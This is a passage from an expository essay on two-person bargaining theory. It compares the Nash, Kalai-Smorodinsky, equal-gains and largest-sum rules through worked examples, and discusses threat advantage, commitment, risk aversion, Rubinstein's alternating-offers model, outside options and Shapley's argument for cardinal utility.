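Only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution meets these conditions. To prove this, we can rescale the utilities so that failing to agree is worth 0 to each person and each person's largest gain is 1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is then an efficient point (x, x). Now we consider only the agreements (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (x, x) and the lotteries among them. This smaller set is symmetric, so a rule that meets the conditions must select (x, x) from it. Adding the remaining agreements doesn't change either person's largest gain, so by monotonicity neither can end up with less than x. Since (x, x) is efficient,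 the rule must select it from the full set too.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's monotonicity condition, however, doesn't cover every case in which new agreements become possible. Under the law that limits Jack to 50 cents, their solution gives Bill ⅔ of the dollar. If the law is repealed, every earlier deal is still possible, but Bill's share falls to ½. Nash's solution harms neither of them in this case. Kıbrıs shows that a rule giving both people equal utility gains never makes anyone worse off when new agreements become possible, but such a rule has to compare Bill's utility with Jack's.

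### Four rules for Bill and Jack

Bill and Jack's barter shows how much the rules' results can differ. Bill's largest possible gain is 18 and Jack's is 8½. The last column of this table gives the result after we multiply all of Jack's numbers by ten, which leaves his preferences unchanged, but still shows his gain in the original units for easy comparison.

| Rule | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | After multiplying Jack's numbers by ten |
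|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 12 | 5 | same deal |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 11.17 | 5.28 | same deal |
| Equal gains | 6.75 | 6.75 | Bill 16.36, Jack 1.64 |
| Largest sum | 14 to 18 | 4 to 0 | Bill 0, Jack 8.5 |

The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gains rules differ only in how likely Bill is to get the knife. He is certain to get it under Nash's rule, has an 86 per cent chance under Kalai and Smorodinsky's, and has a 12.5 per cent chance under equal gains. The largest-sum rule doesn't select a single deal, because every efficient deal from (14, 4) to (18, 0) has a total of 18.

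As the last column shows, the equal-gains and largest-sum rules need utilities that are comparable between people, while Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule don't. We could make the largest-sum rule scale invariant by first dividing each person's gain by the largest gain he could get. For Bill and Jack, the revised rule selects (12, 5), the same deal as Nash's rule.

Bill does better under Nash's rule than under Kalai and Smorodinsky's, and Jack does worse, so they could start arguing about axioms. Nalebuff (2019) writes that when two ways of looking at a problem lead to different splits, each side will choose the way that favours it. He was describing his own negotiation with a partner 2,000 times the size of his side. The partner could buy ingredients at lower prices, and the two sides had to decide how to split the $5 million this could save.

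Kıbrıs describes a game by Eric van Damme that settles such arguments. Each person names a rule. If the rules disagree, nobody may receive more than his own rule gave him, and both rules are applied again to the agreements that remain. Suppose Bill names Nash's rule and Jack names Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Bill can then get at most 12 and Jack at most 5.28. Nash's deal is still available, so Nash's rule still selects it. But Jack's largest possible gain has fallen from 8.5 to 5.28, so his rule now gives him only 5.12. In the next round it gives him 5.05, and he ends up with the 5 that Nash's rule gives him. Van Damme proved that, for a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both people to name Nash's rule.

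This doesn't show that Nash's rule is fairer. The game shrinks the set of possible agreements every time the two disagree, and a rule that satisfies independence ignores that kind of change, so Jack could reasonably object to the game.

### Gauthier on equal concessions

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that rational bargainers would make equal relative concessions. He deliberately used bargaining theory both to work out what rational people would agree to and to derive moral principles from that agreement.

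In Gauthier's account, each person first claims the most he could get without driving the other away. Bill claims 18 and Jack 8.5. They can't both have what they claim, so each must concede something. Gauthier measures each concession as a fraction of the gain first claimed, which is the same whatever units we use for a person's utility. Each person wants to concede as little as possible, but neither can expect someone equally rational to make a larger relative concession than he would make himself. So they choose the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. With two people, this is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Bill and Jack each give up 38 per cent of their claims. Under Nash's solution, Bill would give up 33 per cent and Jack 41 per cent.

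Schelling's reply to Harsanyi applies here too. If Jack and Bill both expect Jack to concede more, Gauthier needs a reason other than symmetry to call Jack irrational.

It is also unclear why the opening claims should matter so much, since Bill was never going to get 18. Frederik Zeuthen's 1930 theory instead compares what each person would lose by giving in with what he would lose if the talks failed. Suppose Bill proposes Nash's deal and Jack proposes Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Bill would lose 0.83 of his 12 by accepting Jack's proposal, or 6.9 per cent. Jack would lose 0.28 of his 5.28 by accepting Bill's, or 5.2 per cent. Jack has proportionally less to lose by giving in, so he should concede. Harsanyi showed in 1956 that concessions of this kind lead to Nash's solution. Zeuthen's theory and Kalai and Smorodinsky's both use proportions to avoid comparing utilities between people, but they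 differ on which proportion should matter.

### A defence without independence

Mariotti's argument for the Nash solution starts from a principle that the philosophers Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen developed. Under this principle, one outcome is fairer than another if it is better for both people, or if it would be better for both once its two utilities were swapped. An outcome of (3, 6) is therefore fairer than (5, 2), because swapping its utilities gives (6, 3), which is better than (5, 2) for both. The principle is weak enough that someone who favours the largest total utility and someone who favours the worst-off person could both accept it.

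Applying the principle requires comparing how well off two people are, which Nash's utilities don't allow. Mariotti thinks that such comparisons are meaningful but that an arbitrator usually lacks the information to make them. A cautious arbitrator would therefore want a rule that never breaks the principle, whatever the correct rate of exchange between the two people's utilities is.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can break this requirement. Suppose that one unit of Jack's utility is worth 2.25 of Bill's. In Bill's units, the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal gives Bill 11.17 and Jack 11.87, and Nash's deal gives Bill 12 and Jack 11.25. Nash's deal makes Bill the better-off person instead of Jack, but the better-off person gets 12 instead of 11.87 and the worse-off person gets 11.25 instead of 11.17.

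Nash's solution never fails in this way. Swapping two utilities doesn't change their product, so any outcome that was better for both after a swap would have a higher product than Nash's, which is impossible because Nash's solution has the highest product available. Mariotti proves that no other scale-invariant rule always satisfies the principle. His proof doesn't use independence, and it also works without lotteries.

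This argument may not persuade Jack. The Kalai-Smorodinsky deal violates the principle only if one unit of his utility is worth between about 2.12 and 2.42 units of Bill's. At any other rate, the principle ranks no possible deal above the Kalai-Smorodinsky one.

Schelling had drawn the opposite conclusion about comparisons, arguing in a long note that Nash's theory is attractive only if utilities can't be compared even in principle. If they can, an arbitrator might do better to adopt a convention for comparing them, even an arbitrary one, as long as it suits the purpose of the arbitration. An arbitrator who has a rough idea of the exchange rate between the parties' utilities would ignore useful information by choosing a rule only because it is safe at every possible rate.

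### What people judge fair

Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel tested such rules against people's judgments in *On Dividing Justly* (1984). They asked applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between Jones and Smith. In one version, the two men want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each fruit of either kind. In another version, they want the fruit for its taste. Jones would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and dislikes avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either.

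| Jones gets | Smith gets | Value to Jones | Value to Smith | Chosen, needs | Chosen, tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600 | 600 | 8% | 9% |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 600 | 900 | 0% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 800 | 800 | 82% | 28% |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 900 | 750 | 8% | 24% |
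| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 1,200 | 600 | 2% | 35% |

If both men get nothing without an agreement, Nash's solution is the last row, which only 2 per cent chose for needs and 35 per cent for tastes. If they would split each kind of fruit equally without an agreement, it is the row with 9 grapefruit for Jones, which 8 per cent chose for needs and 24 per cent for tastes. The two versions have the same graph, so neither Nash's solution nor any other rule that uses only the graph can explain why people chose differently in them.

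Yaari and Bar-Hillel also lowered the vitamin Smith gets from each fruit to 20 milligrams. Most respondents then gave him more fruit, so that both men still got equal amounts of the vitamin. Nash's solution would stay the same, because the change only rescales Smith's utility. In other questions, the numbers came from the men's beliefs about the fruit. Yaari and Bar-Hillel concluded that a theory of just division has to distinguish between needs, tastes and beliefs.

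Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, found more support for Nash. They asked American adults to advise a local health department on which of three proposals was the "best compromise" among three equal-sized groups. The proposals cut waiting times, travel times or the cost of a visit, or added years of life. In the main set of scenarios, each group's benefit was 1, 51 or 101 units. Some participants saw a bar chart in which the proposal with the largest sum of benefits covered the most area, some saw a chart of boxes in which the proposal with the largest product had the most volume, and others saw both charts or neither. The table shows their choices when the sum and the product favoured different proposals, with 216 answers in each row.

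| Chart | Highest product | Largest sum | Third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% |

The product rule was most popular with the chart designed to make the sum easy to see, so the charts probably didn't create the preference. But with benefits of only 1, 51 or 101, the product and sum rules have different clear winners only when one proposal gives every group 51 and another gives one group 1 and the other two 101 each. The product rule favours the first proposal, but people could also choose it simply because they like equal shares.

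Two further results from Moore and colleagues help to distinguish support for the product rule from support for equality. They found the same preference in scenarios with benefits drawn at random from 1 to 101, where the two rules disagreed about 17 per cent of the time. They also report that when the product rule disagreed with a rule favouring the worst-off group, people strongly preferred the product rule's choice.

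## Does the solution favour the stronger party?

Nash's solution divides the gains from a deal, so it depends on what each person would have without one. Suppose Bill and Jack have $100 to divide and both value money linearly. If neither would get anything without a deal, the solution gives them $50 each. If Jack would get $40 without a deal and Bill would get nothing, the deal creates only $60 of gains. Nash's solution gives each of them half of that, so Bill gets $30 and Jack gets $70.

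In simple cases like this one, Bill's share is

(100 + d₁ − d₂) / 2,

where d₁ and d₂ are the amounts Bill and Jack would get without a deal. Each extra dollar that Jack would have without a deal moves 50 cents from Bill to Jack, which also gives Jack a reason to exaggerate. Reducing what Bill would have by a dollar is worth just as much to Jack. A bargainer can therefore raise his share either by improving his own position or by damaging the other person's.

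Choosing a different rule doesn't necessarily help Bill. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gains rules also give 30 and 70 here, because they too measure gains from the disagreement point.

### Threat advantage

The philosopher John Rawls objected to this kind of result in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His example was R. B. Braithwaite's solution to a quarrel between two musicians with adjoining rooms, Luke the pianist and Matthew the trumpeter. Each would most like to play alone, and would next prefer that the other play alone. But Luke prefers silence to both of them playing at once, while Matthew prefers the noise to silence. Braithwaite's method, which differs from Nash's, gives Matthew more of the evenings. Rawls attributed this to Matthew's "threat advantage" and thought the method lacked a morally acceptable starting point.

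We can see the same problem in Nash's solution by making up some utilities for one evening.

| Who plays | Utility to Luke | Utility to Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Luke only | 10 | 4 |
| Matthew only | 4 | 10 |
| both | 0 | 2 |
| neither | 2 | 0 |

If both men would play without a deal, Nash's solution gives Luke one evening in three and Matthew the other two. Luke then averages 6 and Matthew 8, each 6 more than without a deal. If neither would play without a deal, Luke gets two evenings in three. The men's preferences and the ways they could agree to share the evenings are the same in both cases.

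Rawls repeated the objection in later work. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a passage in which Rawls denies that threat advantage, political power, wealth or native endowments are "the basis of political justice". Rawls was writing about the principles that should govern a society's basic institutions, so someone could accept his argument and still think a house seller may fairly ask for more because she has another offer.

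The usual reply is that we can't expect people to accept less than they could get alone. Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, calls it a "very mild requirement" that both bargainers do better than the disagreement point. But this requirement only means that Jack should get more than $40, and an equal split already gives him $50. To justify giving him $70, we have to treat the $40 as his before the bargaining starts and divide only the rest. That might be fair if he would earn the $40 through his own work, but it looks much less fair if he would get it by taking something of Bill's.

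Binmore answers that the Nash solution "has no merit as an ethical concept" and is only a forecast, so Rawls's objection doesn't affect it. An arbitrator can't give this answer, because he is recommending a deal.

### When the parties choose their threats

In Nash's 1950 paper, the bargainers could refuse to deal but could not harm each other. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to cases where threats matter. As Binmore and colleagues describe the model, each person first makes a binding threat about what he will do if they fail to agree, and these threats determine the disagreement point. The two then bargain and reach Nash's solution for that point.

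Luke and Matthew can each threaten to play or to stay silent. The table shows how many evenings Luke gets for each pair of threats.

| | Matthew threatens to play | Matthew threatens silence |
|---|---|---|
| Luke threatens to play | one third | all |
| Luke threatens silence | none | two thirds |

Luke gets more evenings by threatening to play, whatever Matthew threatens, and the same is true for Matthew. So both threaten to play, and Luke gets a third of the evenings. Nash proved that the threat game always has an equilibrium, meaning a pair of threats that neither person would want to change on his own, and that every equilibrium leads to the same agreement.

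In the model, Luke and Matthew never carry out these threats, because they reach a deal. Luke wouldn't want to carry out his anyway, because if Matthew is already playing, Luke gets 4 by listening and 0 by joining in. His threat only works if he has made it binding.

Nash modelled the bargaining stage as a game in which both people state their demands simultaneously. If the $100 covers both demands, each gets what he asked for. Otherwise, each gets what he would have without a deal. When Jack has $40 to fall back on, 30–70 and 55–45 are both equilibria, because either man would lose the deal by asking for more and get less money by asking for less.

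Nash got a single answer by making the bargainers slightly unsure how much there is to divide. Asking for an extra dollar then raises the risk that the two demands add up to more than the total, in which case the person asking loses his whole gain. The extra dollar isn't worth asking for if it adds more than about 3.3 percentage points to that risk when he stands to gain $30, or more than 2 points when he stands to gain $50. An extra dollar adds the same risk whoever asks for it, so the person with more to gain stops raising his demand first. Both are content with their demands only when their gains are equal. As the uncertainty shrinks, the demands approach $30 and $70.

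Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, builds a simpler model on the same idea. Two people who would get nothing without a deal each choose how tough to be. Being tougher gets a person a larger share but makes the talks more likely to fail. They split the money equally, because the person with the larger share has more to lose from failure. In Rasmusen's first example the talks fail half the time, but other versions make failure as rare as we like without changing the split.

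### Gaining by binding oneself

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling considers a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to get it for $16,000. If the seller would take anything above $15,000 and both value money linearly, Nash's solution is a price of $17,500. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so she won't believe him if he just says he will never pay more than $16,000.

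In Schelling's example, a buyer commits himself to paying no more than $16,000 for a house by signing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. The house is worth $20,000 to him, so buying it at $17,500 would leave him $2,500 worse off than walking away. The seller can see this, so she has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

The buyer wins by making some outcomes worse for himself. Schelling thinks this is common in bargaining and that "weakness is often strength". Union leaders who expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that the company can afford $2, so that the leaders would lose their positions if they settled for less. A government may negotiate more successfully when its legislature has already limited what it can concede. In these cases the advantage goes to the side that can limit its own options in a way the other side can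 see, rather than to the richer or more powerful side.

The tactic can fail. The seller could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. If buyer and seller each post a letter committing themselves to a price, the letters may cross, binding them to incompatible prices and preventing a sale. Binmore adds that announcing a commitment does not make it binding. Something has to enforce it, and a theory that assumes binding threats should explain what does.

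Commitments create an awkward choice for an arbitrator too. If he takes the buyer's bet into account, he rewards the buyer for making it, but if he ignores it and recommends $17,500, the buyer will refuse.

### Does caution deserve a smaller share?

People who dislike risk also do worse under Nash's solution. Suppose again that neither man gets anything without a deal. Bill values money linearly, and Jack's utility from a share x of the money is x^r, where r is between 0 and 1. The Nash product is

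x^r × (1 − x).

At the highest product, its derivative is zero, so r·x^(r−1)·(1 − x) = x^r. Dividing both sides by x^(r−1) gives r(1 − x) = x, and therefore

x = r / (1 + r).

The lower r is, the more cautious Jack is. We can describe his caution by the guaranteed payment he would like as much as a coin toss for $100 or nothing.

| r | Certain payment as good as the coin toss | Jack's share of $100 |
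|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $50 |
| ½ | $25 | $33.33 |
| ¼ | $6.25 | $20 |

If Jack's utility is the square root of his share (r = ½), he gets one third of the money. From an equal split, giving Jack one more dollar would raise his utility by about 1 per cent and lower Bill's by 2 per cent, reducing the product of their utilities. The product increases if the dollar goes to Bill instead.

Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved a general version of this in 1981. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates their theorem that replacing one bargainer with a more cautious one makes the opponent better off. The theorem also holds for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, although the effect can be smaller. That solution gives Jack $38.20 when he has a square-root utility function.

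The result makes sense as a forecast, because a cautious person is more afraid that the talks will fail and so gives in sooner. Rausser and Simon's work supports this. They show that bargaining strength depends on how a person feels about gambles with bad outcomes, such as no deal at all. Someone can be more cautious than another person about nearly every other gamble and still be the tougher bargainer if he is less afraid of the worst outcomes.

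Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, still find the result puzzling, since a fixed split of a dollar involves no risk. Roth answered that the two bargainers risk never agreeing, but Nash's axioms don't specify how likely that is. Volij and Winter also point out that two people who enjoy risk would toss a coin for the whole dollar under Nash's solution. This agreement is a gamble, yet it stays the same however much each person enjoys gambling.

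The effect depends on expected utility theory, in which a single curve represents both how much someone values extra money and how he feels about risk. Volij and Winter replace it with Menahem Yaari's "dual theory", in which people value money linearly and show their caution in how they weigh probabilities. Two cautious people then split the dollar equally, however cautious each is. If both enjoy risk, the one who becomes more eager to gamble gets less, the opposite of what we might expect from the standard result.

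Caution can even help a bargainer when the deal is risky. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, consider agreements that might leave someone worse off than no deal. If Bill wants a cautious Jack to join a business that could lose money, he may have to offer Jack better terms.

When people simply divide money, it is hard to defend giving someone less for being cautious as fair, partly because poorer people often have more reason to be cautious. Suppose Bill and Jack have the same attitude to their total wealth: for each of them, a given percentage increase adds the same amount of utility. Bill has $10,000 and Jack has $10. If they divide another $100 and would gain nothing without a deal, Nash's solution gives Jack only about $34, because losing the deal would hurt him more.

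An arbitrator who can impose a settlement removes the risk of failure, so he would be giving Jack less because Jack fears something that can't happen. Bill could reply that he would have got $66 by bargaining directly, but that is another appeal to the stronger party's advantage and needs a separate defence.

### Offers and counter-offers

Nash's 1953 model relies on binding threats. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein published a model of haggling without them. Bill proposes a division of the money, and Jack can accept it or refuse and make a counter-offer in the next round. They take turns making offers until one of them accepts. A dollar received in the next round is worth only δ dollars now, where δ is below 1, so both lose by delaying.

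Let x be the share that the person making an offer can keep. If Jack refuses Bill's offer, he will be the one making an offer in the next round, when he can keep x. That is worth δx to him now. Bill therefore has to leave Jack δx, and has no reason to leave him more. This gives 1 − x = δx, and so

x = 1 / (1 + δ).

If the money loses 10 per cent of its value with each round of delay, δ is 0.9. Bill offers Jack $47.37 of the $100 and Jack accepts immediately, because the $52.63 he could get in the next round is worth only $47.37 now. Jack could threaten to hold out for $60, but Bill has no reason to believe him, since refusing would leave Jack no better off. Rubinstein proved that no other division is possible if each player ignores threats the other would have no reason to carry out.

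Bill has a small advantage from going first, which disappears as the rounds get shorter. If the money loses only 1 per cent of its value each round, he gets $50.25. If one of them is more patient, he gets more. Suppose the money loses value at 2 per cent a day for Bill and 1 per cent for Jack. As the gaps between offers shrink, Bill's share approaches one third, which is also his share under a weighted Nash solution that gives him a weight of ⅓. Someone who needs the money for this month's rent may therefore do badly even if he is not afraid of risk.

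Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, calls it "a remarkable coincidence" that Rubinstein's model and Nash's axioms lead to the same outcome. A version of the model shows where the Nash product comes from. In this version, the parties don't mind waiting, but each time one of them refuses an offer, there is a small risk that some outside event will end the talks. Suppose Jack gets $40 if that happens and Bill gets nothing.

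| Risk after each refusal | Bill gets, if he makes the offer | Bill gets, if Jack makes the offer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $31.58 | $28.42 |
| 1% | $30.15 | $29.85 |

With a 10 per cent risk, each man offers the other 90 per cent of the gain the other could expect from making the next offer. Each man's gain is therefore 90 per cent as large under the other's offer as under his own, so the two offers have the same Nash product, here about 898. The agreement with the highest product lies between the two offers, and both approach it as the risk shrinks. For Bill and Jack, that agreement is 30–70.

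Rubinstein's result is sensitive to the details of the model. Binmore and colleagues point out that if money comes only in whole cents and each round of delay reduces the dollar's value by less than 1 per cent, every division of the dollar is an equilibrium. They think the original result is still useful, because bargainers usually care less about such tiny delays than about a cent. The form of the cost of delay matters more. Each round might cost each person a fixed sum instead of a percentage of what they get. In that case, if Bill makes the first offer, he takes everything when his cost is lower than Jack's. When Jack's cost is lower, Bill gets only an amount equal to Jack's cost for one round.

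### When an outside option matters

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied impatience and the risk that talks will break down as reasons for reaching agreement. In both cases the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to agree becomes very small, provided we choose the right disagreement point.

An outside offer doesn't always increase a person's share, although economists who study wage negotiations have often used what each person could get elsewhere as the disagreement point. Suppose Bill and Jack are equally patient and would split the $100 equally, and Jack can leave at any time and accept $40 from someone else. Jack might demand $70 and threaten to leave. Bill can ignore the threat because Jack won't give up about $50 to get $40, so the split stays at 50–50.

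If the outside offer is $60, Jack would leave rather than accept $50, so Bill has to match the offer but doesn't have to exceed it. Treating the $60 as Jack's disagreement payoff would have given Jack $80.

| Jack's position | Bill gets | Jack gets |
|---|---|---|
| He gets $40 if an outside event ends the talks | $30 | $70 |
| He can leave and take $40 | $50 | $50 |
| He can leave and take $60 | $40 | $60 |

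An outside option therefore sets a minimum, which is all the reply to Rawls could justify. Jack can refuse anything below $40, but the $40 offer doesn't entitle him to half of the remaining $60 as well.

*An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) compared the two predictions in the laboratory. The prediction that outside options matter only if someone would actually take them performed well against the conventional one. The theory behind this prediction assumes that people bargain face to face and that nobody can leave without hearing the other's latest offer. Binmore and colleagues describe a variant by Avner Shaked in which a person can leave as soon as the other refuses his offer, as in a deal over the telephone. He can then present an offer as final, and the model has several equilibria, in only some of which the other person believes the threat.

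Negotiators can also keep arguing without either side leaving or the talks breaking down. When impatience is what pushes them to settle, Binmore and colleagues set the disagreement point at what each side gets while the argument continues. In a strike, this is the workers' income and the company's earnings during the strike. The wages the workers could earn elsewhere only set a minimum for their share. Suppose both sides are equally patient and value money linearly, and a settlement would give them $100 a day to divide. If the workers get $40 a day during the strike and the company gets nothing, they would settle at $70 for the workers. If the workers instead have no income during the strike but could leave for jobs that pay $40 a day, they would settle at $50 for the workers.

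An arbitrator in a pay dispute has to choose among these possibilities before measuring anyone's utilities. He needs to know whether failure to agree would mean a longer strike, workers leaving for other jobs, or a court imposing its own terms. He may also have to decide whether to count a threat that one side could carry out but shouldn't. Nash's theorem takes the disagreement point as given, so he has to make these choices himself. If the real alternative is a longer strike but he asks the workers how they value other jobs, he will reach the wrong settlement even if their answers are accurate.

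## Why does the solution need more than a ranking of outcomes?

An arbitrator who has settled on the disagreement point still has to find out what the parties want. The simplest question is how they rank the possible agreements, but when two people are dividing money he already knows the answer, because each prefers more to less. *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, an essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, similarly notes that two people who both want more cake have identical rankings. Rankings therefore don't show whether Jack is cautious or bold, although Nash's solution would give him a different share in each case. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley found a more basic problem, which is that rankings alone can't be the basis for any compromise between two people.

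### Shapley's argument

Suppose Bill and Jack have $100 to divide and get nothing without a deal. We first set each man's utility equal to his share of the money, so that $50 counts as ½. The efficient agreements then lie on the line u₁ + u₂ = 1. If the utilities only have to rank the outcomes, we can replace them with any numbers that keep the same order, such as u₁² for Bill and 1 − (1 − u₂)² for Jack.

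| Bill gets | Jack gets | First numbers | Second numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| $25 | $75 | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.06, 0.94) |
| $50 | $50 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| $75 | $25 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| $100 | $0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The second numbers also add up to 1 in every row, because 1 − u₂ equals u₁ on the line, so Jack's new number is 1 − u₁². Inefficient agreements stay below the line, and no deal stays at (0, 0). The graph therefore looks the same as before, but every agreement between the line's two ends has moved along it.

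Suppose a rule uses only the graph and depends only on how each man ranks the outcomes. If it selects (½, ½) from the first graph, it must select (½, ½) from the second, because the graphs are identical. But with the second set of numbers, (½, ½) is a different agreement, which gives Bill $70.71 and Jack $29.29. Neither man's ranking has changed, so the rule should have selected the same division both times.

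The same contradiction arises for any point that moves. Bill's number stays the same only if u₁ = u₁², so it must be 0 or 1, and the same goes for Jack's. The only points that don't move are therefore the no-deal point and the two ends of the line. An efficient rule can't select the no-deal point, so it has to give one man the whole $100. Kıbrıs uses square roots instead of squares, which moves the other points in the opposite direction but leaves the same three fixed.

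The argument holds only for two people with an unbroken range of possible agreements. If Bill and Jack could only swap their nine objects, without lotteries, the efficient swaps that neither would refuse would give seven different pairs of gains: (18, 0), (16, 2), (14, 4), (12, 5), (8, 6), (6, 7) and (2, 8). A rule could select the middle pair using only rankings. That pair is Nash's deal, but the rule would select it however badly Bill wanted to keep the ball, and adding one option near either end could change the result. Kıbrıs also describes a rule for three people that uses only rankings and leaves all three better off than they would be with no deal.

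Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, concluded that a theory of bargaining needs cardinal utilities, since bargainers must decide "not only what they want but how badly they want it". As de Clippel (2009) points out in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, this result assumes that an arbitrator sees only the graph of utilities. An arbitrator who can also see the dollars can split them equally without knowing how badly either man wants them.

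### What lotteries add

In Nash's theory, the extra information is how each person ranks lotteries over the agreements. With the first set of numbers, Bill likes a guaranteed $50 as much as a coin toss for $100. With the second set, he likes it only as much as a one-in-four chance of $100, so he must enjoy gambling. Jack would now give up a guaranteed $50 only for at least a three-in-four chance of $100.

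So the two sets of numbers describe two different pairs of people, who rank guaranteed divisions the same way but choose differently between gambles. Nash's solution can therefore treat the pairs differently without contradicting itself. It gives the first pair $50 each. In the second pair, it gives Bill $70.71 and Jack $29.29, or a coin toss for the whole $100, which each of them likes just as much as that division.

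The solution still uses a ranking, as de Clippel stresses, but the ranking covers lotteries as well as certain outcomes. If we squared Jack's utility for every lottery but left Bill's alone, Jack's new numbers would put the lotteries in the same order. But a lottery's number would no longer be the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities, and the product formula could select a different agreement. If the two men were dividing $100 and both valued money linearly, the formula would give Jack $66.67 instead of $50. We use expected utilities because the formula is then sure to give Nash's solution, and these utilities don't have to measure how strongly anyone feels.

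Shapley's argument does not depend on probabilities, as he notes in the reprinted *Utility comparison and the theory of games*. Qin and Shubik (2015) discuss his system for deriving cardinal utility from comparisons of the intensity of preferences. In such a system, Bill might say that going from nothing to $50 matters more to him than going from $50 to $100. According to de Clippel, most economists think that utilities of this kind have no practical meaning, because we can't infer them from what people choose.

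### Comparing Bill with Jack

If Jack multiplies all his numbers by ten, he will still make the same choice between any two lotteries. The larger numbers add no information about him, and scale invariance means that the change can't affect the outcome. Jack therefore can't get more by insisting that everything matters enormously to him, though he can change the result by changing his numbers relative to one another.

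It also follows that we can apply Nash's rule without deciding whether 12 units of Bill's utility are more than 5 of Jack's. Many economists have welcomed this because they think nobody could make that comparison. Narens and Luce (1983) trace these economists' arguments to principles like that of Jevons, who saw no way to compare "the amount of feeling in one mind with that in another".

INET's essay disputes the textbook claim that Nash's solution involves no comparison between people. Suppose Bill and Jack are dividing $100. Bill values money linearly and Jack's utility is the square root of his share, so the solution gives Bill $66.67 and Jack $33.33. Moving one more dollar to Bill would raise his gain by 1.5 per cent and lower Jack's by the same percentage. The solution is the point where these two percentages are equal, and the essay argues that weighing one person's percentage against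 the other's means comparing the two people.

That seems right, but the percentages come from how each man would choose between lotteries, not from comparing their satisfaction. We could find out each man's choices separately. If Jack took very little pleasure in anything but made the same choices, he would get the same share.

Shapley showed how to derive a rate of exchange between two people's gains from the solution. If we divide Bill's gains by 12 and Jack's by 5, Nash's barter deal gives both men the same gain and has the largest total of any possible agreement. No other agreement has both properties, even when we choose a scale that makes its own gains equal. For example, if we rescale the gains at the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal to 1 and 1, they total 2, but Nash's deal totals 2.02 on the same scale. So the solution treats 12 of Bill's units as equal to 5 of Jack's.

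However, this rate results from the bargain and is not a fact about the two men. When they can also use money, the solution gives each of them 9 units and the rate becomes one to one, although neither man has changed.

### The Nash product in terms of risk

Nobody haggles by multiplying utilities, and it is hard to recommend a settlement to two people when the formula behind it means nothing to them. Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra (1992), in *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution and Its Extension*, define the solution without using any utility numbers. Let p·x stand for a lottery that gives agreement x with probability p and otherwise no deal. An agreement y is the Nash solution if two things hold for every other agreement x and every probability p:

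- if Bill prefers p·x to y, then Jack likes p·y at least as much as x;
- if Jack prefers p·x to y, then Bill likes p·y at least as much as x.

Whenever one bargainer would risk a breakdown to get something better than y, the other would run the same risk to keep y.

We can test Nash's barter deal, worth 12 to Bill and 5 to Jack, against some of its rivals.

| Rival deal (Bill's gain, Jack's gain) | Who wants it | Largest risk of no deal he would run to get it | Largest risk the other would run to keep Nash's deal |
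|---|---|---|---|
| (14, 4) | Bill | 14% | 20% |
| (18, 0) | Bill | 33% | 100% |
| (6, 7) | Jack | 29% | 50% |
| (2, 8) | Jack | 38% | 83% |

The first alternative is the deal in which Bill keeps the ball. Bill would demand it if the chance of success were above 12/14, so he would accept up to a 14 per cent risk of ending with nothing. Jack would accept a risk of up to 20 per cent rather than give in, so Bill's demand fails.

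The deal at (14, 4) fails the same test. Suppose Jack demands the ball, creating a 17 per cent risk that the talks will collapse. Jack would take that risk, but Bill would give up the ball to avoid it.

The product comes from comparing these limits. Nash's deal survives Bill's demand for the ball because 12/14 is larger than 4/5, or equivalently, because 12 × 5 is larger than 14 × 4. So each person can defend an agreement with the highest Nash product against every demand the other might make. Zeuthen compared the same percentages in his theory of concessions.

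This version also explains why a cautious bargainer does worse. Suppose Bill and Jack are considering an equal split of $100, and Bill demands $60. Bill would accept up to a 16.7 per cent risk of no deal to get it. If Jack values money linearly, he would accept a risk of up to 20 per cent to keep his $50, so he can resist. If his utility is the square root of his share, he would accept a risk of only up to 10.6 per cent, and the equal split is no longer stable.

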